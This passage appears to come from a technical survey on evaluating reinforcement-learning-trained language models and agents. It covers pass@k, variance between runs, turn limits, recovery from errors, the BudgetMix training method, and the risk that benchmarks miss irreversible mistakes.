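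A single score can be misleading because sampling is random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each. On mathematics tests with 30 or 40 questions, the standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. When they re-evaluated several small models trained with RL, many of the reported gains were small enough to be explained by random variation.

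Finding out how much a result varies between training runs requires repeating the training, not just the evaluation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs with identical settings was about twice the error from the benchmark's limited size. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL on programming problems with three random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.5 points for a 32B model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7B model. Results for agents probably vary more, since some of their training runs collapse.

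The cost of RL should include the runs that failed. Let $C$ be the total cost of development, $N$ the number of tasks the agent will face, $c$ the cost of an attempt and $p$ its chance of success. With one attempt per task, each solved task costs

$$\frac{C/N + c}{p}$$

Suppose training the data-science agent with RL took five runs at \$10,000 each, and the agent will face 100,000 tasks at \$0.20 per attempt. With a 60% success rate, each solved task costs \$1.17, including training. The untrained agent, which makes up to three attempts and stops when one succeeds, costs \$0.67 per solved task. Counting only the final training run would lower RL's cost to \$0.50, so which option is cheaper depends on whether the failed runs are included. With a million tasks, RL would cost \$0.42 per solved task and be cheaper even with all five runs included.

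Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can also use different amounts of compute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms they tested.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Running exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators usually run a larger number $n$, count the successes $c$, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes a success:

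$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.20 for $k = 1$ and $1 - 56/120 = 0.53$ for $k = 3$. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Which of two agents scores higher can depend on $k$, the number of attempts at each task. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task 30% of the time. At pass@1, the first scores 50% and the second 30%. At pass@64, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores almost 100%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve, from one attempt to 256.

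### Does RL teach anything new?

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether RL lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tasks, each attempted in a single response. The RL-trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as $k$ grew.

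The table follows Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training and gives its scores (%) on 821 new mathematics problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became almost three times as reliable, but by the end of training it could solve about 43 fewer of the problems within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success over many attempts. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to 25 very hard problems from one benchmark and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although that check covered only two problems. In contrast, training on a stronger model's answers increased the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

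*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale. It identified 29 problems that a model got wrong before RL, when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after RL. With random sampling, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts even before RL.

Other studies report that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *ProRL* (2025) trained for much longer than usual and, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), expanded what the model could solve on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model was weak. *RL Grokking Recipe* used a family of artificial programming puzzles that a four-billion-parameter model never fully solved in 128 attempts. After RL in several stages, the model solved all of them.

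Such large gains seem unusual. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected mathematics problems that base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and existing RL-trained models solved only a modest share of them. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) summarises later evidence that long or carefully ordered training can go further, but that RL builds new strategies only from skills the base model already has.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being unable to solve a problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts still has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. A larger $k$ makes it less likely that such a problem is counted as unsolvable, but *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that at very large $k$ the measure shows only whether success is possible at all. The paper proposes counting the tasks that a model solves at least a given share of the time, such as 50%. By that standard, RL can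 add many abilities that a developer would care about, even if the model already had a small chance of producing every solution before RL.

### Adding a limit on turns

The tasks an agent can solve also depend on how long each attempt can be. Finding the nationality of a film's director takes two searches, because the agent needs the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt is limited to one search, more attempts won't help unless the agent already knows one of those facts.

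Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore defined pass@(K,T) in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* It is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each has at most $T$ turns. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 200 questions and another with SFT on expert trajectories for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 new questions each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt.

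| Questions | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the RL agent solved five questions that the base model didn't and lost one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded the agent's abilities, but six changed questions are too few to establish this. If each were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. On mathematics problems that neither trained agent was trained on, the RL agent gained three and lost three, which shows how much the sets of solved problems can vary by chance.

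The difference between RL and SFT is clearer. The RL agent could solve nine of the dependent questions that the SFT agent could not, while the reverse was true of one. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. SFT also reduced the number of different search sequences the agent used per question from about 40 to 15, while the RL agent used about 45.

With a single attempt, the base model scored slightly higher than the RL agent on these questions (36.3% against 33.5%), the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues also report that RL shifted probability towards strategies the base model already had, so their explanation is closer to that of Yue and colleagues than their conclusion suggests.

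### When the turn limit is tight

Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to larger experiments in November 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters in four environments:

- Frozen Lake, here without random slips, where the agent crosses a grid in up to 70 turns.
- DeepCoder-MT, where it submits a program, sees the results of unit tests and revises it, up to 10 times.
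- BFCL-v3, where it uses software tools for up to 24 turns.
- InterCode-SQL, where it queries a database for up to 10 turns.

With the full number of turns, the models trained with RL stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose to 128. In the single-turn experiments, the base models had overtaken them. RL also kept its lead with PPO and GiGPO, with two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench.

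Zhu and colleagues then fixed the number of attempts at eight and changed the turn limit, which they stated in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

| Environment and model | Base, 25% of turns | GRPO, 25% of turns | Base, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4B | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Frozen Lake, 8B | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
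| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BFCL-v3, 4B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| BFCL-v3, 8B | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL, 4B | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
| InterCode-SQL, 8B | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

GRPO improved all eight scores by 4 to 20 points with all turns available, and it also improved all eight with half the turns. With a quarter of the turns, the tightest limit, it lowered seven scores and left the other unchanged.

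The 8B model lost 11 points on DeepCoder-MT, where every task can still be solved in so few turns because a correct first program is enough, unlike some Frozen Lake and BFCL tasks. One likely reason for the loss is that GRPO gave the same reward for success on the first program as on the tenth, so the agent had little reason to get the first one right. The agent had also never trained with a short turn limit.

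### Better recovery, but not better single actions

Zhu and colleagues compared the 4B model's actions before and after GRPO. They took states from the middle of attempts, half from each model's attempts, and had each model choose 16 actions in every state. They scored Frozen Lake moves by their exact value, assuming the agent played perfectly afterwards, and DeepCoder-MT programs by the share of unit tests they passed.

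They then repeated the comparison just after introducing an error. On Frozen Lake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model damaged the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| States where RL chose the better action | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
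| Base model's final success after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| RL model's final success after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

RL made the agent better at recovering from mistakes but did not improve its ordinary actions. On BFCL, where the errors were the models' own, the RL model corrected a failed tool call on its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097.

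These measures are limited because a program that fails most of its tests can still provide useful information, and the best move for a perfect player may not suit an agent that makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also describe the errors they injected as proxies for real ones.

RL can also improve individual actions. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) combined outcome rewards with a rubric for individual actions. The model's rate of action errors fell by about 20%, and its overall task score rose from 66 to 71.

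### How plausible steps add up to an unlikely attempt

An RL model can solve tasks that the base model fails to solve in 128 attempts, even if its individual actions are ordinary. Suppose a long task goes wrong eight times, and the agent has to recover each time. The base model recovers with probability 0.3 and the RL model with probability 0.6. The chance of recovering all eight times is $0.3^8 = 0.00007$ for the base model and $0.6^8 = 0.017$ for the RL model. In 128 attempts, the base model has a 0.8% chance of at least one success and the RL model has an 89% chance. The base model could manage any one of these recoveries, but it would need about 10,600 attempts for an even chance of completing the task.

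Zhu and colleagues looked for this pattern in the models' probabilities on Terminal-Bench. They first measured how unlikely each action was under the base model, using the negative log-likelihood summed over the action's tokens. The average was 12.20 for the RL model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped substantially.

They then compared the two models over whole attempts, including the reasoning:

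$$\text{LLR}(\tau) = \sum_t \left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is everything the agent wrote at turn $t$ and $h_t$ is the history before it. For successful attempts by the RL model, this log-ratio reached about 228, so the RL model was about $10^{99}$ times as likely as the base model to write exactly that text. For successful attempts by the base model, the log-ratio reached 26. The gap remained large when Zhu and colleagues compared attempts of similar length.

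This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average log-ratio over all of the RL model's own attempts is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The base model might also solve the same task in different words. The log-ratio shows that small differences add up over a long attempt, but the pass@k curves are better evidence about which tasks the base model can solve.

### Training with different turn limits

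Zhu and colleagues' proposed remedy, BudgetMix, changes only the turn limit during training. For each group of attempts at a task, the algorithm picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt includes the limit and the number of turns left, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. On DeepCoder-MT, the agent therefore gets only one try at writing a correct program in a tenth of the groups.

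With GRPO, the 4B model's score on Frozen Lake rose from 28.7% to 37.6% with a quarter of the turns and from 72.4% to 73.5% with all of them. On DeepCoder-MT, the 8B model's score rose from 31.5% to 45.5% with a quarter of the turns, which put it back above the base model. Averaged over both models, four environments and three algorithms, BudgetMix added 7.5 points at 25% of the turns, 5.3 at 50%, 4.0 at 75% and 1.3 at 100%. It also prevented most of the decline in single actions.

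The results don't include the variation between repeated training runs, but BudgetMix was ahead in all 72 comparisons with fewer than the full number of turns. Some of the gain may come simply from practice with turn limits that the standard agents first encountered in the test. Such a gain is still useful to a developer who expects limits to vary.

Precise rewards for single actions also helped on Frozen Lake, where a program can compute them. No such program exists for BFCL, and neither GiGPO nor PPO solved the problem there.

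### Actions that cannot be undone

The ability to recover from errors doesn't help once an agent has sent the wrong payment or deleted the only copy of a file. Suppose RL raises an agent's success rate but also raises the chance of an irreversible mistake from 1% to 1.5% per action. Over 20 actions, the share of attempts with at least one such mistake rises from 18% to 26%. A benchmark that resets after every attempt and records only final success would show the higher success rate but not the additional mistakes.

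Zhu and colleagues raised this risk but didn't measure it, since their tests scored success and action quality, not damage. Before deploying an agent that can do lasting harm, a developer should count harmful actions separately from failed tasks and test the agent with the turn limit it will have in deployment. A harness can also require a person to approve actions that can't be undone, however the agent was trained.

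### Do the results hold for larger models?

Frontier models are far larger than the ones Zhu and colleagues trained, and they learn from many more environments. Doubling the model's size did not weaken the pattern in their experiment, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. At a quarter of the turns, GRPO lowered the average score by 1.7 points with the 4B model and by 4.3 points with the 8B model.

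The best large-scale evidence on whether RL expands what an agent can solve comes from Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a programming agent built on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. During RL, the agent's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose on tasks kept out of training. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' claim that RL on multi-turn tasks can do more than make existing solutions more likely.

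RL helped SWE-Master, the 32-billion-parameter agent for repairing software, mainly when it had only one attempt at each problem. Song and colleagues found that adding RL after SFT raised its success rate by 3.6 percentage points with one attempt, but only from 70.2% to 70.8% with eight, a difference of three of the 500 problems. The model had already learned from strong teachers before RL, which may have left RL less to add.

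Neither project compared single actions in matched states or tested its agent with very few turns, so it is unknown whether large models share the weakness under tight turn limits. The answer may depend more on the reward than on model size. Cursor's reward included a penalty that grew with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, which encouraged its agent to finish early. The GRPO agents of Zhu and colleagues had no such incentive.
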